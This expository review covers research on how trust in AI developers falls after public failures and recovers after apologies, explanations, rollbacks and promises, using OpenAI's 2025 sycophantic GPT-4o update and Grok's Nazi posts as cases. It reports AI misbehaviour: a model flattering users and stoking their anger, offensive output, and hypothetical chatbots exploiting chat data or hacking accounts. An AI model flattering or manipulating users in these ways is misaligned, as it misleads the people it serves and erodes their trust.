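# How trust in AI developers responds to high-profile failures and promises to correct them

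## What trust in an AI developer means and how it is measured

AI developers are companies that build and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When a model fails in public, the company usually responds publicly by apologising, explaining what went wrong, withdrawing the faulty version or promising to do better. Psychologists and management scholars have long studied whether such responses restore trust in people and ordinary firms. More recently, researchers have asked the same question about robots, chatbots and the companies behind them.

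OpenAI went through most of the sequence in spring 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. That week it admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had fallen short. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained how it had trained the update and why it had launched it even though some of its own testers felt that something was off. OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy in future and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

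After OpenAI's rollback, people no longer talk to the flattering version, whatever they think of the company. The explanation gives them a cause, and perhaps a reason to believe that OpenAI understands its own product. Admitting a bad decision offers some evidence of candour, but also confirms that the decision was bad. The promise concerns future launches, so nobody can check it when it is made. An onlooker might well accept the explanation but disbelieve the promise.

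### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of the research on trust repair starts from a definition in *Not so different after all* (Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues, 1998), which looked for common ground between disciplines that use the word "trust" differently. It defines trust as a psychological state in which someone intends to accept vulnerability because they have positive expectations of another party's intentions or behaviour. Under this definition, a person who has nothing at stake, or who is exposed but expects the worst, is not trusting.

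An earlier definition, from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), adds that the trusting party is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can watch a model in training, so outsiders who trust a developer nearly always do so without being able to monitor it. The paper also separates trust from predictability. A manager who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, and so employees keep bad news to themselves. Similarly, a developer that always releases models before testing them would be predictable without necessarily being trusted.

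Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a party that would justify trusting it. Mayer and colleagues divide these into ability, benevolence and integrity, and the sycophancy episode illustrates each.

Ability means skill within a particular domain. A company may be excellent at training models but poor at noticing when they flatter people. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and anyone who suspects that OpenAI cared more about pleasing users than helping them doubts its benevolence. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting party accepts, which includes acting as one has said one will. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should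 behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A reader who concludes that OpenAI published the document only for appearances doubts the company's integrity.

People can see the same incident as a failure of ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on what they think happened inside the company, and they judge a lapse of skill differently from a lapse of honesty. Mayer and colleagues proposed, without testing it, that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people have third-party reports but little experience of how the other party treats them. Much of the public may never get past that stage with an AI company.

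### Believing, intending and relying

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) divides trust into trusting beliefs and trusting intentions. Trusting beliefs are what a person thinks of another's competence or integrity. Trusting intentions are the person's willingness to be vulnerable because of those beliefs. Reliance is the act of using or depending on a system, and it can continue without either.

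An office worker whose employer has bought everyone a chatbot subscription might believe that the developer is highly competent but not very candid. She would not choose to put a client's confidential papers into its product, yet she uses it every day because her team's work requires it. If the developer then publishes a frank account of some failure, her opinion of its candour may rise while her intentions stay the same, and her usage figures will not reflect the change.

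Mayer and colleagues noted that people cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point about AI, that someone may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. In surveys, citizens sometimes say they would use AI applications that they trust only a little, which *Beyond the machine* discusses as a "trust paradox". Conversely, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated human experts highly but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent.

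### Who trusts whom

A statement about trust should also specify who trusts and who is trusted. Mayer and colleagues blamed part of the confusion in earlier research on writers who left one or the other vague. At least three kinds of party place trust in AI developers, and each is vulnerable to something different.

Users depend on a product that might give them a wrong answer or leak a conversation, and daily use gives them some evidence about it. Members of the public who never use the chatbot depend on the company to hold back a model that could do serious harm, and they have little besides news reports to judge it by. Regulators depend on disclosures, since the company holds most of the information they want about a model. The condition about monitoring matters most for regulators, because one with full access to a developer's records and test results would hardly need to trust it, while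 one without that access has to take much on the company's word.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative US survey from 2023 to measure trust in AI companies, AI technology and government separately. People with more trust in the companies or the technology were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while people with more trust in government favoured regulation. These are correlations from a single year, but they suggest that a developer that loses the public's trust may also lose some protection from regulation.

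The trusted party also needs to be specified, because trust in a model differs from trust in the firm behind it. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party that people perceive as acting of its own will. A company easily fits that description, but a chatbot fits only for users who see it that way. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* that automation researchers have adapted the scheme, replacing ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose. Purpose covers the intentions of whoever developed or deployed the system, so trust in the system still partly concerns the firm.

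Hannig and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university that offered its own chatbot. The university had bought in the model and mainly changed the interface, adding its logo and colours. The 116 respondents who regularly used both systems trusted the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT and believed that it invented facts less often. The researchers suspect that the branding explains the difference, but they compared two real services and did not vary the logo experimentally. In *From resistance to reliance*, an interview study, 16 of 18 radiologists also said that the institution behind an AI system affects their trust in it, and they preferred universities and hospitals to private companies. Two added that their trust would ultimately depend on accuracy.

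*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) classified 230,576 Reddit posts by the reason each gave for trusting or distrusting generative AI. Personal experience was the most common reason. Perceptions of the responsible companies were a separate category, so a developer's statement after a failure addresses only some of the reasons these users gave.

### How researchers measure it

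*Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes two traditions in trust research. Researchers in one infer trust from people's choices, and researchers in the other ask about people's inner states. The main measures of trust in AI each take one of these approaches, and each misses something.

People answer rating scales by marking how far they agree with statements. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such scales, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item version of it. Scores on both change when experimenters make a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predict whether people intend to rely on the system. A high score does not show that the trust is deserved, and it can combine separate judgments about trustworthiness. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) used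 three items: whether the AI doctor seemed trustworthy, whether it was competent and reliable, and whether it was willing to look after patients' interests. An average of the three would not show whether people had changed their minds about the AI doctor's competence or its goodwill.

Trust games put money at stake. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) uses a version whose basic idea later experiments build on. In every round, the first player receives $6 and can take it, which ends the round, or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money triples to $18, and the partner decides whether to return $18, $12, $9, $6 or nothing. (The first player can also be generous by taking $3 and leaving $3 for the partner, but participants rarely did this.) Suppose the first player cares only about their own winnings and expects the partner to return either half the money or nothing.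 Taking the money yields a certain $6, while passing it yields $9 with probability *p*. Passing therefore has the higher expected payoff only if 9*p* > 6, so a player who passes believes the chance of an even split is above two in three.

Repeating the game lets researchers track trust over time rather than measure it once. Each participant in the experiment moved first, and the partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Some participants also received messages from the partner, such as a promise or an apology. Economists call these messages cheap talk because sending them costs nothing and nobody can enforce them. Schweitzer and colleagues compared how often the different groups passed the money to see what effect the messages had beyond that of the partner's actions. The design is limited because people may pass the money because they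 enjoy gambling, and an anonymous partner with a few dollars is very different from a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Measuring trust by people's choices and by their ratings can also give different results at the same moment. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) had 132 students play seven rounds of an investment game with what they believed was a chatbot, though a research assistant typed its replies. In each round the students decided how many of 100 virtual coins to entrust to it, then rated their trust from 0 to 10 after seeing the result. The researchers had arranged losses in rounds four and six. After the first loss the average rating fell by a quarter, from 8.23 to 6.18, but the stake in the next round fell by only 7 per cent. After the second loss the rating fell to its lowest point, 5.53, yet the students then entrusted 79 coins, the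 most of any round. Judged by the coins alone, trust would have seemed higher than ever. Mou and colleagues attribute the increase to students gambling in the last round.

In advice-taking experiments, the participant usually makes a decision, sees an AI system's recommendation and decides again. The experimenter knows which recommendations are right, and so can count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). That makes these experiments the best available test of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the other party is. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 such studies and argue that questionnaires about trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately. The experiments do not measure trust in the company behind the system, since a participant may sensibly accept a correct answer from a system whose maker they would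 not believe on any other subject.

Continued use is the measure of trust that developers can observe most easily. It covers the real behaviour of enormous numbers of people, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat records reveal little about users' private beliefs and later decisions. Measuring trust this way also counts office workers as satisfied customers when their subscriptions are compulsory.

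Among these measures, only polls both reach the general public and can include questions about specific companies. But each poll measures trust at a single moment, a limitation Lewicki and colleagues found in most trust research, so one poll cannot show trust falling or recovering. Polls taken before and after an incident can show a change, though other events in between may have caused it, and some respondents will never have heard of the incident.

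### Why repair differs from building trust

Trust repair is anything done after a violation to raise trust again. Chen and colleagues judge its success by comparing trust before the failure (T₀), just after it (T₁) and after the response (T₂). Some repair has occurred if T₂ is higher than T₁, but repair is complete only if T₂ returns to T₀. In the investment game, the students' average rating fell from 8.23 to 6.18, then rose to 7.34 one round later, a recovery of 57 per cent of the lost trust. The chatbot had reported the loss and then made money in the next round, without apologising. Because trust can recover without an apology, an experiment on apologies needs a comparison group that receives none.

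Kim and colleagues give three reasons to expect trust to be harder to repair than to build. First, people usually trust strangers a surprising amount, assuming the trust is warranted until something shows otherwise. A violation destroys that assumption, and trust can fall below where it began, so there is more to regain. Second, the offender must overcome negative expectations as well as create positive ones. Pessianzadeh and colleagues treat distrust as active suspicion, with an expectation of deception or harm, rather than just a low level of trust. Third, people remember the violation, and it continues to affect how they see whatever the offender does next.

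The argument about good faith applies reasonably well to a new chatbot user, but less well to someone who already thought AI companies were reckless. That person did not presume good faith to begin with, so a failure confirms their opinion. Experiments that begin with an unknown job candidate or a fictitious company reveal little about such people.

### The possible responses

A developer whose model has failed can respond in seven ways, and most combine several of them:

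- An apology accepts responsibility and expresses regret.
- A denial rejects the accusation as untrue, or puts the responsibility on someone or something else.
- Silence leaves the accusation unanswered.
- A technical explanation gives the cause of the failure, inside the system or in the developer's own process.
- A rollback withdraws, pauses or reverses the model, update or feature that failed.
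- Compensation gives the people affected money or something else of value.
- A corrective promise commits the developer to behave differently in future.

The different responses to a failure can overlap. Schweitzer and colleagues list an offer of restitution, an explanation and a promise among the possible elements of an apology, so one apology could include several of the other responses. For their experiment, they limited the apology to saying sorry, expressing remorse and reproaching oneself so that they could test the promise separately. OpenAI's two statements of 2025 accept fault and give long explanations and promises, but neither uses the word "sorry". The team behind Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, did apologise outright in July 2025 after Grok had posted Nazi references. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it also blamed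 a faulty update, removed the code responsible and published the chatbot's new instructions. Because the announcement combined so many responses, a later change in users' trust could not show which of them had worked.

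## Why a failure is read as incompetence or as dishonesty

When an AI model fails, people outside the company rarely know why, so they infer what kind of developer would let it happen. Trust researchers usually sort these inferences into two classes. People see a competence violation when they blame the failure on a lack of skill or care, and an integrity violation when they blame it on dishonesty or on principles they reject. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, people could see either kind of violation, depending on whether they think the developer missed the fault or knew about it and kept quiet.

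### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

In 1979 the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed that people have assumptions about which behaviours a trait allows. They called these assumptions hierarchically restrictive schemas. In Kim and colleagues' summary, people think that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and the task, but that an unskilled person cannot perform above their level. A single excellent performance is therefore good evidence of skill, while a single poor one is weak evidence against it.

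People judge honesty the opposite way. They expect an honest person not to cheat in any situation, but they expect a dishonest person to behave honestly whenever it pays or someone is watching. So they infer much more from one dishonest act than from one honest act. Someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler after years of good conduct. For competence, where one success can settle the judgment, Kim and colleagues give the example of a baseball player who hits one home run and is still considered a home-run hitter after striking out.

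*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which Reeder and other colleagues later tested these assumptions. Participants thought that a very dishonest person would try to act very honestly for a reward, but that a very honest person would be less likely to act very dishonestly for one. They also doubted that a very unintelligent person could pass for brilliant, but found it easier to imagine a brilliant person passing for very unintelligent.

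Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, produces the same asymmetry. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an observer is 80 per cent sure that a firm is competent, and thinks that competent firms fail with probability 0.2 and incompetent ones with probability 0.5. After one failure, the observer's belief that the firm is competent becomes:

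(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.26 ≈ 0.62

One later success lifts it to about 0.72. Now suppose the observer is 80 per cent sure that the firm is honest, and thinks that honest firms deceive with probability 0.01 and dishonest ones with probability 0.3. After one deception, the belief that the firm is honest becomes:

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.008 / 0.068 ≈ 0.12

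One later honest act raises the observer's belief in the firm's honesty only to about 0.16. With these numbers, two successes in a row restore the original belief in the firm's competence, but it takes ten honest acts in a row to restore the belief in its honesty. Even ten is optimistic, because it assumes that a dishonest firm still deceives 30 per cent of the time after being caught. If the observer thinks a dishonest firm would behave as well as an honest one under scrutiny, no amount of good behaviour there will change the observer's mind.

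In this example, the deception does so much damage because it is 30 times as likely to come from a dishonest firm as from an honest one. The failure is only two and a half times as likely to come from an incompetent firm as from a competent one. Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, argue that the asymmetry depends entirely on how common people think a behaviour is. Outstanding skill and serious immorality both seem rare, so both strongly affect people's impressions.

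If that is right, minor and common dishonesty should do less harm, and there is some evidence that it does. Rusconi and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which extreme bad behaviour, such as causing an accident and driving off, outweighed extreme good behaviour. The effect disappeared with milder acts, such as pushing to the front of a queue. In their own studies, participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly, which is the opposite of what the schema predicts for extreme cases. An AI developer that slightly exaggerates a test score might therefore lose much less trust than one that hides a data leak, although the participants judged individuals, not companies.

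A bad reputation may also be less fixed than the embezzler example suggests. In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), participants predicted the choices of two "deciders" who could give a stranger painful electric shocks in return for money. One would do it for about £0.43 a shock, while the other wanted £2.40. The researchers matched the two sets of choices so that both revealed equally much about the decider's character. Participants were less certain of their opinions of the nastier decider and revised them faster. Another group showed no such difference when predicting the scoring of a strong and a weak basketball player. People can evidently change their minds about someone they think is bad, but ordinary good behaviour gives them little reason to do so when a firm has been caught lying.

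### An error compared with a choice

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the cause of a failure matters when the harm is the same. In the study, 44 students, nearly all Dutch, carried out two simulated military patrols on a computer. A virtual partner led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. Half the students had a human soldier as their partner and half had a four-legged robot, but an experimenter in the next room controlled both.

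Partway through each patrol, a bomb went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. On one patrol, the partner then admitted that its advice had been bad because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged having exposed the student to danger. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, just after it and again after the explanation.

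| Explanation | Quality rated | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner admitted an error, its perceived benevolence and integrity recovered almost fully, and its perceived ability recovered partly. After it said it had acted deliberately, perceived ability also recovered somewhat, but integrity barely changed and benevolence fell further. Ability recovered at least as well after the admission of error as after the claim of deliberate action, although Kox and colleagues had expected an admission of technical weakness to do little for it. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than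 the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

The two explanations gave different causes, but they also differed in how the partner took responsibility. By saying "I failed to advise you correctly", the partner accepted blame in a way that the other message did not, and Kox and colleagues accept that this may have worked as an apology. A fairer comparison would have had the partner express equal regret for the choice. The students also said they were about as willing to take either partner on another mission, so their lower opinion of the partner's motives did not clearly affect whom they would rely on.

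Deliberate choices don't always do lasting damage to trust, either. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that at one point declined to help. It told half of them only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone out of the building. Trust, rated from 1 to 10, dropped sharply in both groups. By the end it had recovered to 7.89 among players who knew the reason, almost exactly its level before the refusal, but only to 6.21 among the others. Average ratings of the robot's integrity rose over the game among players who knew the reason and fell among the others.

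Both robots put something else ahead of the participant. Most people would accept rescuing a bystander as a good reason, but saving time by endangering a teammate is much harder to defend. A developer that explains a deliberate decision is asking people to approve of its reasons, and if they disapprove, the explanation may reduce their trust further.

### What turns an error into a breach of integrity

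Folger and Cropanzano's fairness theory, which comes from workplace research, helps explain how a technical fault becomes a moral matter. According to the theory, people hold a party accountable when they see that harm occurred, believe the party could have acted differently, and judge that it broke an ethical principle. An unforeseen bug meets only the first condition, but people can conclude that the other two are met when more facts emerge.

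**Ignored warnings** show that the firm could have acted differently. *Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) draws on research in which people see poor aptitude as outside a person's control and immorality as within it. A warning makes a failure seem more controllable. The paper also describes a scheme in which a carer who forgets a dose of medication commits a competence violation if their memory failed, but an integrity violation if they were not paying attention. Somebody probably has doubts about every major release, so vague unease among testers, such as OpenAI's testers had about the sycophantic GPT-4o, is weaker evidence against a company than a specific report of the fault that later caused the harm.

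When a failure results from **a known trade-off**, people can see a motive for it. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, the partner at least took the risk for a mission that the student participant shared. A company that accepts a risk to its users to launch before a competitor, or to keep them paying, has a motive that its users do not share. Kox and colleagues cite earlier research in which robots that acted out of self-interest lost more in perceived benevolence and integrity than in perceived ability. This suggests a trade-off for profit would do at least as much damage as one for speed.

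**Concealing a failure** is a separate act, and it can be dishonest even if the failure was innocent. Under the schema account, an observer who learns of a hidden failure weighs both the fault, which competent firms sometimes have, and the cover-up, which honest firms hardly ever attempt. In the illustration above, the fault alone would leave the observer's belief in the firm's honesty at 0.8, while the cover-up would cut it to 0.12.

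**A false account afterwards** has a similar effect, and Zhang's experiment offers some direct evidence. In it, 291 students at an American university watched videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, working as a healthcare assistant that answered questions about prescriptions. The robot made a mistake and then apologised, denied that it was at fault or did nothing to repair trust. Across 743 viewings, trust based on the robot's integrity averaged 4.64 out of 7 when it did nothing and 4.25 when it denied fault. Trust based on its competence did not differ significantly. The viewers had just seen the mistake, so the robot's denial gave them a reason to doubt its honesty that the mistake alone had not.

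In the experiment's control video, the robot answered perfectly. Compared with that video, all twelve combinations of mistake and response lowered the robot's perceived competence, but only six significantly lowered its perceived integrity. Those six included all three in which the robot denied fault.

### Biased output and flattery

Some AI failures are hard to classify even when the facts are fairly clear. Suppose a model that screens job applications marks women down because past decisions in its training data did so. This looks like incompetence if the developer never thought to check, and like a lack of integrity if it found the bias and released the model anyway. But even in the first case, a rejected applicant may reasonably feel that treating women worse is wrong in itself, and that a company that cared about fairness would have checked.

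*Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) suggests that how people interpret a failure depends partly on who loses out. In the study, 40 people played Space Invaders against one robot while a second robot helped both sides, sometimes very unequally. Participants then explained the helper's behaviour in their own words. When the helper favoured their opponent, 23.4 per cent of their responses mentioned bias, compared with 10.9 per cent when it favoured them. Participants who had benefited were more likely to think the robot was adjusting its strategy from round to round.

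Flattery is even harder to classify as incompetence or dishonesty. A developer may train a model on users' ratings because it wants the model to be helpful, and discover only later that users give high ratings to flattery. At that stage the failure is mainly one of competence, because the developer chose the measure that rewarded flattery but did not intend the result. If the developer then finds that flattered users come back more often and leaves the model as it is, the failure becomes a known trade-off, even though the model's behaviour has not changed. Users could not tell the difference from their conversations, because they would need to know what the developer had measured and when.

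The behaviour itself is also ambiguous. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) points out that the friendly cues that make a chatbot pleasant to use can also deceive people, and that users take part in their own deception. One user may enjoy the compliments and see nothing to forgive, while another may feel manipulated on learning why the chatbot gave them.

### How well the distinction holds

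People who see the same behaviour often disagree about what kind of failure it is. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people invented conversations in which a chatbot broke various moral rules. In one, meant as a case of betrayal, the chatbot revealed that it had been using a person's chat history to improve itself and increase profits. Six participants called this bad, six called it good, and most of the rest had mixed feelings. Some thought the user should have known better, and no participant described the chatbot's behaviour as disloyal. In another, meant as a case of harm, the chatbot belittled someone who had asked for a confidence boost after a bad day. Some participants objected that the chatbot was unkind, and some that it had not done what the user asked.

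Benevolence fits neither class. Kim and colleagues' scheme and Zhang's experiment both leave it out, yet it suffered most when the partner in the patrol experiment explained its choice. The partner had been candid and had shown no ill will, and Kox and colleagues concede that its choice did not clearly breach either benevolence or integrity. An AI developer could be in the same position if it announced that it would release models quickly and fix problems later. It would be keeping its word, and its engineers might be excellent, but users would still learn that their safety came second.

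Judgments of competence and honesty also affect each other. *'If Immoral Then Unable'*, published in 2026, reports four experiments with 1,418 participants in total. In one, people inferred low ability from immoral behaviour more strongly than they inferred low morality from incompetent behaviour. A developer caught lying may therefore also lose some of its reputation for skill, while one that only bungles a release may keep most of its reputation for honesty.

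The most basic objection is that people may not think a machine can have integrity. Claure and colleagues let participants answer "does not apply" when rating the helper robot. Participants chose this answer for an average of 41 per cent of the items about moral trust, but only 5 per cent of those about performance. Self-interest also played a part, as those whom the robot had favoured chose "does not apply" for half of the moral items, and those it had disadvantaged did so for about a third.

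Zhang argued that people treat a robot's technical failures as failures of competence, including ones they might call careless or dishonest in a human. The experiment compared logic failures (a relevant but wrong answer), semantic failures (an irrelevant answer) and syntax failures (no answer). After logic failures, an apology in which the robot blamed itself produced more competence-based and integrity-based trust than a denial did. After semantic failures, the apology produced more integrity-based trust only, and after syntax failures there was no significant difference. Earlier studies had found that apologies work better than denials for competence violations and worse for integrity violations, so Zhang concluded that viewers had seen the logic and semantic failures as incompetence.

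This reasoning is indirect because it assumes the rule about apologies and denials, and Zhang cites other studies in which apologies did better after every type of violation. If those studies are right, we can't infer from the result how viewers classified the failures. The same conclusion has better support in the finding that many of the mistakes lowered perceived competence without significantly lowering perceived integrity.

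One of Zhang's results points the other way. Across all the robot's responses, integrity-based trust was lowest after logic failures, at 4.35, compared with 4.71 after syntax failures. Zhang suggests that an error in a partly correct answer is harder to catch, and so may look like an attempt to deceive. Language models often make this kind of error, since the answers they make up, known as hallucinations, are usually fluent and plausible. Many users seem to excuse it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20 per cent reported a small loss and 31 per cent a large one. Some in the last group had not known that models hallucinate until the survey showed them an example.

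People make moral judgments about machines when the behaviour looks deliberate. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot that handed something over directly with one that played tricks first, as ice-cream sellers in Turkey do to amuse customers. Participants enjoyed the tricks and rated the trickster as more competent, but also as less ethical, less transparent and less benevolent. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people blamed an AI system that hacked bank accounts more than the user who had only asked it to make money. For the students on Kox and colleagues' patrols, having a robot rather than a soldier as a partner made little difference to how they reacted to either an error or a choice.

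The objection matters less for AI developers than for robots in a laboratory, because a company has executives who know things and make decisions, and few people find it odd to call a company dishonest. Someone can regard a chatbot's false answer as a glitch and still think that its maker lied about how often such glitches occur. One of Banks's interviewees made a similar distinction, saying that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it".

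## Who is blamed for what a model does, and how distrust spreads

Once people decide that a failure was careless or dishonest, they have to decide whom to blame. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice, she could blame the chatbot, the AI developer that built the model, the bank that deployed it, or herself for following the advice. She may also start to distrust other banks' chatbots, even though they have given her no reason to.

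### How much an algorithm's mistake costs the firm

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) tested whether people think better of a company when an algorithm, rather than an employee, causes a harmful mistake. In one experiment, 403 people read about an investment firm. Those who read that a computer program had lost customers' money rated the firm 4.55 on average, compared with 3.63 among those who read that a financial manager had lost it. Other participants read about the firm without any mistake, and their ratings were similar whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31). So people were reacting to the source of the mistake rather than showing a general preference for algorithms.

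The same thing happened when participants had money to give away. Srinivasan and Abi paid 157 people $1.50 each and told them about an electronics retailer whose Covid fundraising campaign had referred to "the Chinese Virus". All of them read that the retailer had apologised and changed the slogan. They could then donate part of their pay through the retailer. They gave 21 cents on average if told that an algorithm had designed the advertisement, and 8 cents if told that managers had. Across the studies, the advantage of blaming an ordinary algorithm was between a quarter and just over half of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

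Srinivasan and Abi explain the leniency with a theory that people hold a culprit less responsible for harm when they see less agency in it, meaning less capacity to intend and to act. To test this, they had 251 people read about Fiat Chrysler's recall of 4.8 million vehicles over a cruise control defect. Participants saw less agency in an algorithm than in employees (3.65 against 4.87 out of 7), held it less responsible (4.53 against 5.11) and rated the company higher when the algorithm was at fault (4.59 against 4.17).

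In the study's statistical model, the chain from less agency to less responsibility accounts for only about 0.13 of the 0.42-point difference in the company's rating. The questions about responsibility covered only the source of the error, so they don't measure how much participants blamed the company's management. Even participants who had read about an algorithm thought a human was involved. When asked how far a human at the electronics retailer had caused the offensive slogan, they gave an average answer of 5.81 out of 7.

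If people excuse a firm because its algorithm seems mindless, a more humanlike algorithm should protect the firm less from blame. Four experiments tested this, each using a different humanlike feature. The figures are average ratings of the company or, in the last row, of a university that had wrongly rejected Asian American applicants.

| Humanlike feature | Participants | Algorithm without it | Algorithm with it | Employees |
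|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name, "Charles" | 372 | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Learning from past data | 310 | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Interacting with customers | 328 | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.37 without, 3.48 with |
| Judging personality, not test scores | 400 | 4.46 | 3.76 | 3.99 without, 4.28 with |

In the first three experiments, the humanlike feature eliminated the advantage. In the fourth, it reversed the advantage, so the university looked worse when an algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities than when its staff had.

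A modern chatbot learns from data, converses, gives opinions on subjective matters and often has a name. In the experiments, any one of these features was enough to remove the firm's protection from blame, so a chatbot's developer will probably get little leniency. The experiments predate ChatGPT, though, and people who now use chatbots every day may think about algorithms differently.

Srinivasan and Abi also tested what a company should promise after an error. They told 368 people that Fiat Chrysler would increase either human or technological supervision of its manufacturing. People rated the company lower when it promised human supervision (4.13) rather than technological supervision (4.71) after an algorithm's error, but higher when it promised human supervision (4.63) rather than technological supervision (4.15) after an employee's error. Every participant heard one of the two promises,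 so the study can't show whether either was better than promising nothing.

### Where the blame goes

The companies in these stories used algorithms, and participants did not learn who had built them. When a story includes the developer, people seem to shift blame away from the user more than from the AI system. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, adding a developer lowered participants' ratings of the user's role but left their judgments of the AI system largely unchanged. Participants held the developer causally responsible even when they gave the AI system a leading role.

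They also judged a developer that had ignored its test results for profit about as harshly as one that had run no tests. Fairness theory would suggest judging the first developer more harshly, because it knew it could have acted differently. However, the two stories also differed in how much freedom the AI system had, so the similar judgments do not establish that people blame disregard and negligence equally.

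Other research has mixed findings on how much people blame the machine itself. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about risky decisions by a person, a corporation or an AI system. When harm followed, they blamed the AI system least. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a human who is easier to hold culpable, such as the system's creator. In another experiment, though, 248 people consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident.

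Courts have to assign a machine's share of the blame to someone who can pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide the fault for harm involving a generative AI system, then to divide it again without the system as an option. The paper assumes as a benchmark that the firm deploying the system should absorb all of the system's share, much as employers generally cannot escape liability by pointing to an employee's independent decisions. Any share that moves to the user or the victim instead counts as "blame leakage". One juror's seemingly fair reasoning, that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", could leave an injured person bearing part of the system's fault.

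### From one failure to other systems

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied how likely people think a second algorithm is to fail after a first one has. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, all about government services. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care fell from 56 hours to 32 after either an algorithm or a person recalculated it. Participants then rated the likelihood that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get such calculations wrong. The average rating on a 7-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a nationally representative US sample (4.81 and 4.30) and among people with a background in technology (5.30 and 4.78). Each gap was about a third of a standard deviation.

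Longoni and colleagues call this effect algorithmic transference and think it arises because people believe algorithms are much alike. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more alike than human officials (5.60 against 4.46), and this belief accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in expected errors. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference to the effect. In another study, some participants also read that each state used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the expected risk of an error by the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a person.

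Human oversight had a similar effect. The expected risk of error fell from 5.39 to 4.30 when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. In the Fiat Chrysler study, human supervision gave the company a worse rating, but Srinivasan and Abi asked for an opinion of a company that had already failed, while Longoni and colleagues asked whether a future decision would be wrong. A plan to put people in charge might make errors seem less likely and also suggest that the company's technology isn't good enough.

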